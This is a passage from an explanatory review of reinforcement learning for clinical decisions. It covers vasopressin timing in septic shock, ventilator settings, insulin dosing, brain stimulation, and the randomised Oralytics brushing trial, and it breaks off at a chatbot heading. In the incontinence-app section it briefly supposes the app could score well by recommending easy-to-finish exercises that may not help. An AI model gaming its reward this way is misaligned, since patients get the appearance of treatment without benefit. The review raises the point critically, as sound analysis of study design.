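Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first and may add a second one, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a much narrower problem than the AI Clinician's. Each hour, the program chooses only whether to start vasopressin, so it has two actions instead of 25. The reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and the norepinephrine dose.

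The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, the program recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. The program also tended to recommend starting it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg per kg per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors.

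Weighted importance sampling gave the program an advantage of 31 points of reward (confidence interval 15 to 52). On the smaller Californian test group, the advantage was 15 points (−48 to 129). In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' decisions matched the program's, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

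Testing in 227 other hospitals makes it unlikely that the program merely learned the habits of five Californian hospitals. But the comparison has the same weakness as the matching doses in the AI Clinician study. Doctors chose when to start vasopressin for reasons that the records only partly contain, and this can be true in every hospital. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the program recommended it, only 338, or 14 per cent, first received it in the recommended hour.

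Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for hidden confounding more carefully than many earlier studies did. They tested whether agreement with the program predicted if a death fell in an odd or an even time block, which it could not plausibly affect. They also tested whether a made-up rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock predicted mortality. Neither association was significant. These checks can expose some kinds of bias, but passing them doesn't rule out others.

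They also calculated an E-value of 1.46 on the risk-ratio scale. By the same formula, hidden links of only about 1.27 could extend the confidence interval to include no effect. Links of that size are quite plausible in intensive care. The study had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could affect both treatment and survival.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. At one large group of hospitals, adding hospital and unit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.87 and an interval that just included no effect. The estimates the paper reports still point in the same direction, but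 the main interval of 0.73 to 0.91 understates how uncertain the benefit is.

Vasopressin in general has looked less promising in randomised trials. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that they have found only low-certainty evidence of a reduction in mortality (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected and urges caution. However, those trials did not test the OVISS rule, and vasopressin might help more if doctors started it in the right patients at the right time. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* mentions that a secondary analysis of one major trial suggested a benefit in less severe shock, but that nobody has confirmed it.

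*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial of a closely related question. Hospitals switch between two strategies: adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute, or waiting until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from the assigned strategy if a patient needs something else. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps on average, but it does not test the program's decisions for individual patients. A good result for the lower threshold would make the OVISS advice more plausible, but hospitals might then not need a program, since they could simply use the threshold.

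### VentPilot: agreement with advice on ventilators

In October 2026, a team of Korean and American researchers described VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. The program recommends settings for mechanical ventilators, which breathe for patients who can't breathe well enough by themselves. It learned from the records of 3,002 adults and also took account of specialists' preferences, so it used doctors' judgement directly instead of only inferring it from their past decisions.

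The researchers tested VentPilot on the records of 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. The analysis used weights to adjust for recorded differences between the patients, but doctors had not used VentPilot to treat any of them. These differences in ventilator-free days are associations, so a hospital can't use them to predict how many days its patients would gain if doctors followed the advice.

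Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. A patient whose lungs are recovering well may need only routine settings, which the program would also recommend, and will probably come off the ventilator sooner anyway. A doctor treating a patient who is getting worse may try unusual settings for reasons the record captures badly. The weights can correct for such differences only as far as the hospital recorded them.

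The VentPilot researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which scored the program higher than the doctors. That estimate is in units of the study's reward and is separate from the extra ventilator-free days. It is based on the same records, so it does not remove the uncertainty about unrecorded reasons either. The researchers call for further clinical evaluation of the program's safety, usability and impact. A randomised trial that gave only some doctors VentPilot's advice could directly measure its effect on ventilator-free days.

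## Insulin dosing: a simulated trial and a trial in patients

Predictions made from old records are easier to check for insulin than for sepsis treatment, because insulin lowers blood glucose within hours and a cheap meter can measure the effect. Researchers have a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The usual target range for glucose is 3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). High glucose damages the body over time, and very low glucose can cause unconsciousness or death.

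### When the cause appears after the effect

Grouping data into fixed time windows can make measurements taken after a dose look as if they were available before it. To prevent this, *Off by a beat* recommends pairing the doses in each window with the measurements from the window before. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that this remedy can put events in the wrong order.

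Suppose the windows run from 8 a.m. to noon and from noon to 4 p.m., and a patient's glucose is a normal 8 mmol/L all morning. At 1 p.m. it is 15, and at 1:14 a nurse raises the insulin rate. The processed log pairs the higher rate with the morning's average of 8 and puts the reading of 15 in the next state, which is treated as the result of the dose. The nurse therefore appears to have given extra insulin to a patient with normal glucose, which then rose.

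Frost and colleagues looked for such cases in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop. More than 70 per cent of these pairs fell within a single window, which made the insulin change appear to come before the reading. The share was high even with one-hour windows and grew with wider ones.

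The share is high because staff respond quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. If a reading is equally likely to come at any point in a window, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same one-hour window 77 per cent of the time and in the same four-hour window 94 per cent.

In effect, the processing creates hidden confounding, because the reading of 15 influenced both the dose and the later glucose level but is missing from the state the program receives with that dose.

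Averaging can also hide danger. Readings of 3 and 9 average out at a normal 6, so the dangerous low disappears.

### Thirty virtual patients

To measure how much harm this does, Frost and colleagues ran a trial in the diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). They used 18 for training, six to decide when to stop training, and six for the final test. A run lasts up to 48 hours. The program sets the insulin infusion rate based on the current glucose level, the current infusion rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrates. It earns reward for keeping glucose in range. If glucose falls below 0.6 or rises above 33.3 mmol/L, the run ends with a penalty of 10,000 points.

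Another program, trained online in the simulator, chose the doses in place of a clinician. Frost and colleagues used a version that reached about 70 to 80 per cent of the program's best performance, so that it was competent but left room for improvement. The time between its decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. The original log contained 10 million steps and every input the program had used, so it left out nothing that had influenced the doses.

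They then made three altered copies of the log. One treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and the others used two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained behavioural cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning 50 times each on every copy, and let the resulting programs treat the six test patients.

| Version of the log | Performance compared with the stand-in clinician | Predictions of fitted Q-evaluation |
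|---|---|---|
| Original timing | Conservative and implicit Q-learning clearly better | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute steps | Only implicit Q-learning better, and only modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No program better | Much too high |
| Four-hour windows | Every program worse | Much too high |

Programs trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60 per cent worse than those trained on the original log. Cloning did especially badly with windowed data, and nearly all of its runs ended early because glucose reached an extreme limit. Only programs trained on the original timing consistently increased the time in the target range and reduced the number of runs that ended early. Frost and colleagues got very similar results in a small grid world where a program has to avoid lava.

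For the windowed logs, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns for the six test patients that were 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. These patients' data had the same windows. The programs had learned doses that work well in a sequence of events that never happened, and the evaluation was based on the same sequence.

A hospital with only windowed records would therefore have predicted a large improvement from a program that was worse than its current care, and it might have started a human trial on that evidence. Sun and Tang's comparison of time steps in sepsis also relied on evaluation from old records, which failed here.

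### Keeping the real time between decisions

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original timing and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, which allows the time between decisions to vary. When the program learns the value of a dose, its training target is

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

Here Δt is the number of ten-minute steps until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime, and V(s′) is the value of the patient's state at that decision. Training used a γ of 0.99, so V(s′) is multiplied by 0.99 if the dose lasted ten minutes and by 0.89 if it lasted two hours.

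The discounting probably matters less than the content of each record, which now includes the patient's condition when the dose was chosen, the dose, and everything that happened until the dose could next be changed. A program can learn from these records that an infusion rate safe for ten minutes may be dangerous if nobody can change it for two hours.

The log with ten-minute steps loses that information, although it keeps events in the right order. It records a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions to use the same rate, so a program trained on it chooses doses as if it could correct a mistake after ten minutes. Such programs also did worse than expected when the simulator allowed a decision every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions give a program more chances to reach states missing from the log, where further mistakes are likely.

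The harm could be smaller in a hospital. The simulator provides only a few measurements, so averaging them may lose more information than averaging a full patient record. The time between decisions was also random, whereas real doctors tend to return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues did not test methods that learn a model of the patient. Their simulator measured glucose at regular intervals, so the trial shows only the effect of irregularly timed decisions.

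The recommendation would also be harder to follow in a hospital than in the simulation. The simulated log recorded every decision, including decisions to leave the infusion rate unchanged. A real log records when a nurse changed the rate, but often not when someone checked the patient and decided to keep the rate the same.

### From old records to patients

Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three tested a policy in people and only two in a simulator. Both simulator studies and one of the three studies in people concerned blood glucose. In 43 of the 50, researchers resampled their data into regular intervals, and only one study explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

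*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) is one of the 45 that relied only on old records, so it tested its model on patients whom the model had not treated. It uses fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how well the model's insulin doses would work, and it compares patients' time in the target glucose range with how far their actual doses differed from the recommended ones.

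Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went further and tested their program, RL-DITR, on patients. They developed it from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who received insulin in two Shanghai hospitals between 2013 and 2021. They divided each day into seven steps, one before and one after each meal and one at bedtime. These steps match the usual times for measuring glucose and giving insulin, so they probably distort the order of events less than arbitrary four-hour windows would.

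RL-DITR combines a patient model, which predicts how a person's glucose will respond to insulin, with a policy model, which recommends doses of 1 to 40 units. Training makes the policy model more likely to recommend doses that were followed by good glucose levels, either in the recorded data or in simulations with the patient model, and penalises differences from the doses that doctors gave. This penalty is a form of behavioural cloning, which Wang and colleagues included to keep the doses within a safe range.

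The patient model's predictions for the following day were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in the internal test data and 2.3 mmol/L in the external test data. These errors are more than a third of the width of the target range, so good results with the patient model alone would be weak evidence that a dose is safe. RL-DITR also scored better than the other methods tested when evaluated with importance weighting, but importance weighting has its usual weaknesses when the logged decisions were made by people.

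### What doctors thought of the advice

Wang and colleagues therefore asked doctors to review the recommendations. In the first test, RL-DITR and 15 doctors recommended doses for the same 40 patients, and a panel of three experienced specialists provided reference doses. The table shows how much, on average, the doses from RL-DITR and the doctors differed from the panel's.

| Source of the dose | Average difference (units) |
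|---|---|
| Doctors with 1–3 years of experience | 1.46 |
| Doctors with 4–7 years | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Doctors with 8–20 years | 0.95 |

The panel also rated the plans for safety and effectiveness without knowing who had made them, and the ranking was the same. In a second test, with 40 cases from a hospital that had not supplied training data, specialists compared each of the program's plans with what the treating doctor had prescribed. They preferred the program's plan 64 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent when they judged the same cases again at least two weeks later.

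In the third test, endocrinologists at the bedside reviewed 40 plans for 20 current patients. At the second review, after working with the system for a while, they were willing to use 77.5 per cent of the plans.

Reviews like these can catch a dose a specialist would find alarming, and they put nobody at risk. But they measure agreement with specialists, which a program could achieve by imitating good doctors. They can't show whether a dose that differs from the specialists' choice would have been better or worse for the patient.

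### Sixteen patients and no control group

The trial ran in 2022 at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, with 16 patients hospitalised to get their glucose under control. All received doses based on RL-DITR for up to five days. A doctor checked the recommendations twice a day and could reject them, but accepted 90.2 per cent. The patients ate standard meals, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

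Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 per cent, while time below it hardly changed, going from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent. No patient had high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids in the blood) or severe hypoglycaemia, which Wang and colleagues defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode that required another person's help.

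These results show that doctors on a working ward could use the program and usually agreed with it. If it had often caused dangerously low glucose, some cases would probably have appeared in the trial. But the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the program, because patients with high glucose usually improve in hospital when they get regular meals and doctors adjust their insulin.

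Wang and colleagues chose the number of patients for the trial using earlier data, which suggested that mean glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when doctors adjusted the doses without the program. In the trial, it also fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR. The program may have been as good as the doctors, but the trial provides no evidence that it was better.

Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out rare harm. Even if 17 per cent of such patients would have a severe episode, a group of 16 would have none about one time in twenty. The safety result is harder to interpret because doctors rejected about a tenth of the doses, which may have included the most dangerous ones. The trial therefore provides evidence about RL-DITR with a doctor checking its doses, but little about how safe it would be alone.

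### What a control group changed

Zhongshan Hospital also tested another insulin program, iNCDSS, first without a control group and later with one. Chen, Chen and colleagues developed it from the records of 3,275 patients (*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, 2023). iNCDSS is a supervised model that predicts insulin doses, so it is closer to behavioural cloning than to reinforcement learning. In the uncontrolled trial of 23 patients, daily glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L, a larger drop than with RL-DITR.

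Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, then randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior endocrinologists. Over five days, the iNCDSS group spent 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range and the doctors' group 73.6 per cent. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so chance could easily explain it. Average glucose was also similar, at about 7.8 mmol/L with iNCDSS and 8.0 with the doctors, so most of the fall in the uncontrolled trial would probably have happened under good ordinary care.

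The trial by Ying and colleagues still met its goal of showing that iNCDSS was at most 6 percentage points worse than senior specialists, because the confidence interval ruled out a larger loss. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. A program that matches a specialist could be very useful on a ward that has none, but this trial took place on specialist wards, where doctors reviewed the doses and accepted 98.9 per cent of them.

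The result doesn't carry over to RL-DITR, which learned its doses differently. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that the label "AI-assisted" covers many methods. Zhongshan Hospital has also planned a randomised trial in general wards. In August 2025, Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* listed it as recruiting 140 patients.

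### Brain stimulation and bladder training

The second of the three human studies, *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023), tested a learned policy in four patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. Standard devices stimulate the brain at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects. The learned policy adjusted the strength every two seconds according to the patient's brain signals. In supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, it used 20 to 55 per cent less energy than constant stimulation, and most symptom measures showed no significant difference. But with only four patients and short sessions, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of symptom control.

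Gao and colleagues could generate their own data instead of relying on routine medical records. At first, a computer chose the stimulation strength at random, between a safe minimum and the level that doctors had already set for the patient. Later logs also included sessions with learned policies. The logs therefore had good coverage, and no doctor's unrecorded reasons influenced the strength from moment to moment. Between monthly visits, the researchers trained new policies offline and predicted which would work best. They tested the most promising at the next visit, with sessions of constant stimulation in between for comparison. They report that their predictions ranked the policies accurately.

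The third study, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026), tested an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. Fan, Huang and colleagues developed the app from the bladder diaries of 150 patients. It adjusts pelvic floor exercises and schedules for drinking and urinating, and clinicians can override it. Sixteen other men used it for three months, without a control group. The median number of leaks fell from seven to four a day, and median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams.

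Many of these men would probably have improved anyway. Eleven of them had had surgery only one to three months earlier, and *Efficacy of a Modular App-Based Pelvic Floor Muscle Training Program* (2026) notes that continence can return gradually over as long as 24 months. Fan and colleagues rewarded the app when the men completed their exercises and kept using it, and left leakage out of the reward because it changes slowly and varies a lot between patients. An app with that reward could score well by recommending exercises that are easy to finish, whether or not they help. The researchers did not compare the app with a fixed exercise plan, so the pilot can't show whether reinforcement learning made any difference.

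## Oralytics: a clinical trial that records its own choice probabilities

The brain stimulation researchers had a computer vary the treatment at random so that doctors' unrecorded reasons would not affect the data. Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, also chooses at random, and it calculates the exact probability of every choice before making it. The program learns online, by testing its choices on people in the trial, but its log is close to ideal for offline analysis.

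### Two decisions a day for 70 days

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, or 140 times per person, the program decided whether to send a prompt to the person's phone an hour before their usual brushing time. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* lists the kinds of message, including feedback on earlier brushing and the chance to win a gift for oneself or for a charity.

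The outcome is the number of seconds a person brushes, minus the seconds they press too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. People stop noticing prompts if they get too many, so the reward is this score minus a penalty for sending another prompt to someone who has recently had a lot.

The program accounts for the future only through that cost. Oralytics uses a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that considers the reward of the current decision and ignores how the decision changes later states. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that a model of longer-term effects would probably have been too inaccurate to help, because brushing is erratic and 140 decisions provide little data.

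### A weighted coin with limits

For each decision, the program looks at the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, the number of prompts they received in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. It then calculates the probability of sending a prompt:

$$\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\rho\big(f(s)^{\top}\beta\big)\big],\qquad 0.2\le\rho\le 0.8$$

Here f(s) is the list of those features plus a constant, and β is a list of weights, so their product is the predicted gain from a prompt. The value of β is uncertain, so the program averages over all the values that are plausible given the data so far. The function ρ turns a predicted gain into a probability, rising smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the gain increases. The chance of sending a prompt therefore stays between 20 and 80 per cent, however strong the evidence that it will help or be useless. The program then decides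 at random, with that probability, whether to send one. Every Sunday, it recalculates which values of β are plausible, using everyone's data and the probability of each earlier decision.

The limits come from HeartSteps, an earlier app that suggests physical activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives two reasons for the limits. They let researchers use the data to evaluate other policies after the study, and they stop the program from locking itself into one policy. The second reason matters for the problem of rare actions. If an action does badly in its first few tries through bad luck, an Oralytics-style program still tries it at least one time in five, and later outcomes correct the estimate.

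*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a program that uses the same idea. It keeps many randomised versions of its Q-function, which vote on whether to send each activity suggestion. The share of votes in favour, again kept within limits, becomes the probability of sending it, and the program returns that probability with the decision. If 97 of 100 versions voted to send a suggestion and the limits were the same as in Oralytics, the probability would be capped at 0.8.

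### Designing a program from records without prompts

Researchers can't easily change an algorithm in the middle of a clinical trial. US rules for publicly funded trials require them to register the treatment in advance, and in Oralytics the algorithm is part of the treatment. Trella and colleagues therefore did most of their experiments before the trial, using old records.

The team had data from two earlier studies of tooth brushing. ROBAS 2 followed 32 people for about a month, and ROBAS 3 followed 31 people for 90 days. The team used ROBAS 2 to set the penalty for frequent prompts and ROBAS 3 to build a simulator with a separate model for each person. The simulated people realistically skipped many brushing sessions, since the participants in ROBAS 3 had missed 53 per cent of theirs.

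But neither study had sent any prompts, so the records contained only one action and no evidence about what a prompt would do. The team had to add assumed effects to the simulator and test the program under several versions of it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a program copes with sparse, noisy data, but it can't show whether prompts work.

The first evidence on that came from a pilot study, in which an early version of the program sent prompts to nine people for 35 days. The pilot was too small to support a new simulator, so Trella and colleagues used it, along with the judgement of behavioural scientists, to set the program's starting estimates. These were that a prompt would add 53 seconds if the person had opened the app the day before and nothing otherwise, with wide uncertainty around both. In the main trial, the program used them for all its decisions until the first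 Sunday after the fifteenth participant had joined.

### What a stored probability is good for

In the invented ward example, recording each patient's true chance of treatment would have made up for the missing severity column. Oralytics records that chance for every decision.

Suppose people brush less on hectic evenings, but nobody records which evenings are hectic. The program may send more prompts on those evenings because it responds to something related, such as poor brushing over the past week. Simply comparing evenings with and without prompts would then make prompts look less effective than they are, but an analyst can correct this by using the stored probabilities in importance weighting. The choice depended only on the stored probability and a random draw, so hidden confounding of the choice is impossible.

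This protection covers only the decision to send a prompt. The trial did not randomise whether people read the prompts or opened the app. Comparing people who read many prompts with people who read few would reintroduce hidden confounding, because conscientious people probably read more prompts and brush more.

The limits on the choice probabilities also cap the weight of any recorded decision at 1/0.2, or 5, whether the policy being evaluated always sends a prompt, never sends one, or mixes the two. If the program had been free to go down to 1 per cent, a single decision could have had a weight of 100. The cap should also keep the effective sample size to at least about a fifth of the number of decisions. Trella and colleagues have usable data on 72 people, or 10,080 decisions, so any policy for a single decision would have an effective sample size of about 2,000 or more. The Korean stroke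 registry, with more than four times as many patients as Oralytics has decisions, had an effective sample size of only 94. The figure of 2,000 is somewhat too high, because decisions about the same person are not independent.

### When the software crashed

A stored probability is useful only if the app did what the log records. To prepare for failures, the team had the program write a schedule of prompts every morning for the rest of each person's 70 days and send it to the phone. The schedule used the latest data for the current day, a rough guess at the person's state for the following two weeks, and a 50 per cent chance for every decision after that.

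Oralytics had three fallbacks. If a phone didn't receive the new schedule, it used the last one it had. If the program couldn't make a schedule, it sent prompts with a probability of 0.5. If a person's data was damaged or missing, the program stored what there was but didn't learn from it.

All three fallbacks were needed. The program went down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 people, whose phones kept following their old schedules. It also failed to read its database on three days, one of them during the November outage, and up to seven people got schedules drawn at 50 per cent probability. Problems with the data on app use affected one person on each of eight days. Sending nothing until somebody fixed the problem would have been simpler, but it would have left stretches in the log where one action had no chance of happening. With the fallbacks the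 team chose, the phones still followed random draws with known probabilities, though the analyst has to use the probability from the schedule each phone was following at the time.

Other failures had no fallback. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one from early in the trial, when staff noticed that very few people had any prompts scheduled. The program was working, but the software that passed its schedules on to the phones didn't wait long enough to receive them and sent some people blank schedules. The team fixed the fault by the next working day and recorded which people and decisions it had affected. Without that record, the log would have shown a 20 to 80 per cent chance of a prompt for these people, when the real chance was zero.

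A sister trial, which tested the MiWaves app for young adults who use cannabis, had a similar problem. Staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the program had no record of the removals, so one person received the decision meant for another.

In both trials the team also checked whether any probability had gone outside its limits, and none had. The largest loss of data in Oralytics came from an unrelated engineering fault, which saved the records of seven of the 79 participants incorrectly and left those records unusable.

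### Long policies and shared data

The cap of 5 applies to the weight of one decision. For a policy that covers a whole week, the weights of 14 decisions multiply, so the largest possible weight is 5¹⁴, or about 6 billion. The trial recorded 720 weeks of data. Even if the program had always given the policy's choice the maximum probability of 0.8, only about 32 of those weeks would match a fixed policy on every decision. At the same probability, only one participant in 37 trillion would match it for the full 70 days.

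Importance weighting alone can therefore use the log to evaluate one prompt reliably, or perhaps a day of prompts, but not a 70-day policy. To compare whole policies, the team built a second simulator from the trial data, which brings back the usual dependence on a model. On average, the simulator reproduces the trial well, with no brushing at 47.3 per cent of decisions compared with 47.7 per cent in the real data. But for individual decisions, its brushing times differ from the real ones by an average of 48 seconds.

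Another difficulty is that the participants' records are not independent. Because 140 decisions are not much to learn from, the program used *full pooling*, which means it fitted one policy to everyone's data. If the first participants happen to brush well after evening prompts, the program sends more evening prompts to everyone who comes later. Standard formulas for confidence intervals treat each person as a separate experiment, so the intervals may be too narrow. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but its uncertainty is hard to calculate.

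This is one reason Oralytics uses the smooth function ρ. Thompson sampling, a more common method, sends a prompt with a probability equal to the program's confidence that the prompt will help. If prompts make no difference, that confidence depends on chance and could settle near 0.1 in one trial and 0.9 in the next, no matter how many people take part. A smooth function gives nearly the same probability for estimated gains just above and just below zero, so a repeat of the trial should produce a similar policy.

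Trella and colleagues ran both versions 500 times in the new simulator and concluded that pooling was worthwhile. People brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds with a separate policy for each person. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is only about a third of a second, and there was no clear difference among the people who brushed least. A team that cared most about simple statistics could reasonably have chosen separate policies.

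### What the program learned

Trella and colleagues then tested whether the program had learned anything real. They picked 16 situations, and for each one they re-ran the trial 500 times in a version of the simulator where a prompt had no effect in that situation. If the real program's estimates looked like those from the simulated trials, it had probably learned nothing there. They highlight three of the 16.

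| Time | Recent brushing | Prompts in past week | Opened app the day before | What the program came to believe | Compared with simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of decisions | No | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | Probably real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

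The second row goes against the starting beliefs from the pilot, which favoured prompts for people who had opened the app. The third row is a useful warning because the program's estimate rose steadily over the trial and looked convincing until the team checked it. The check is fairly informal. It compares graphs for 16 situations, enough that one or two could look real by chance.

The paper doesn't report whether the prompts improved brushing overall, because the team planned to analyze that separately. The random draws should allow a good estimate of a prompt's immediate effect, but they can't show whether people brush better with the app than without it, because everyone in the trial had the app. The team planned to test that in a second phase with a control group, starting in spring 2025.

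Other researchers have already reused the log. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used data from 68 of the participants to test a method that decides earlier whether to send a prompt when a person's brushing times are hard to predict. The timing matters because a prompt can't help someone who has already brushed, and people don't always brush when they say they do.

### Randomising drugs more than once

Some drug trials already have logs like this, but with far fewer decisions. In a *sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial*, researchers randomise patients at the start and again later, often depending on how they are doing. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of 400 patients to drug A or drug B. After eight weeks, half are better. For each of the others, a second coin toss decides whether they switch drugs or add a second one.

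To evaluate the policy "start with A, and switch if it doesn't work", the analyst uses the 100 patients who got better on A, with a weight of 2, and the 50 who didn't and then switched, with a weight of 4. The weights of these 150 patients add up to 400. The sepsis studies could use a much smaller share of their patients. The share is larger here because there are only two decisions and the protocol fixes both probabilities in advance. This design is also common outside drug research. For example, *The LvL UP trial* (Castro, Mair and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial of this type for a mobile lifestyle programme.

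Unlike these trials, Oralytics changes its probabilities as results come in. The equivalent in a drug trial is *response-adaptive randomisation*, in which new patients become more likely to get whichever treatment has done better so far. Its supporters argue that it is unethical for a trial to keep giving half its patients a treatment that looks worse.

The opposing argument is also partly ethical. Suppose drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and drug B 40 per cent. A trial with 100 patients on each leaves 100 people uncured. If two-thirds of the patients get A, the trial needs 225 people for an equally precise comparison, 150 on A and 75 on B. Fewer people get the worse drug, but 105 are left uncured, and doctors outside the trial wait longer to learn which drug is better. Early results are noisy, so the probabilities may at first move towards the worse drug. And if the patients who join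 later are less ill, the drug that more of them receive will look better than it is, although an analyst with the stored probabilities can correct for that.

A trial of life support for newborns with failing lungs, published in 1985, shows what can go wrong when an adaptive design has no limits on its probabilities. The first baby was treated with a new machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and survived. The second received standard care and died. The odds of being assigned the machine then rose so quickly that the next ten babies all received it, and all survived. Many doctors wouldn't accept a comparison with only one baby on standard care, so others ran further trials, including a British one with 185 babies and equal groups. The machine did save lives, but many more babies died under standard care before the question was settled. A lower limit of 20 per cent on the chance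 of receiving either treatment would have put more babies on standard care in the first trial and might have prevented some of the later trials, though it's not obvious that this would have been better for the families involved.

Regulators are still deciding what to require of adaptive trials. On 25 June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline called E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation. GMP Compliance's *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* explains that the guideline covers confirmatory trials, and that in an adaptive design researchers plan before the trial how to change it based on accumulating data. Drug companies mostly welcomed the draft, but they objected to having to justify an adaptive design when a conventional one seems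 to need less explanation (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

E20 was still a draft in the summer of 2026. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, ICH adopted only one final guideline at its June meeting, an annex on good clinical practice, and was due to meet next in Prague on 17 and 18 November.

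### The price of a 20 per cent chance

Guidelines can specify how to plan and report such a trial, but not whether it is acceptable to make the less promising choice one time in five. For Oralytics, this is easy to accept because a wrong choice does little harm. If a prompt adds 20 seconds of brushing, withholding it from a fifth of the people who need it reduces brushing by an average of 4 seconds per decision. An unnecessary prompt is a small annoyance, and a participant can ignore it or delete the app.

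On the invented ward, the treatment lowered mortality among severely ill patients from 60 to 40 per cent. A program with the same limits would withhold it from at least a fifth of them, even after learning that it works. Out of 500 severe patients, at least 20 more would die than if everyone received the treatment. No ethics committee should allow this, even though the log would be excellent.

Limits of this kind can still work for drugs if a good doctor might choose any of the options within them. The brain stimulation study and the vasopressin trial both keep to such options. Doctors in the vasopressin trial can also depart from the assigned threshold, so some treatment decisions again depend on reasons that aren't recorded. The analyst therefore has to compare patients by the threshold assigned to their hospital, whatever treatment they received.

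## Chatbots trained on recorded conversations

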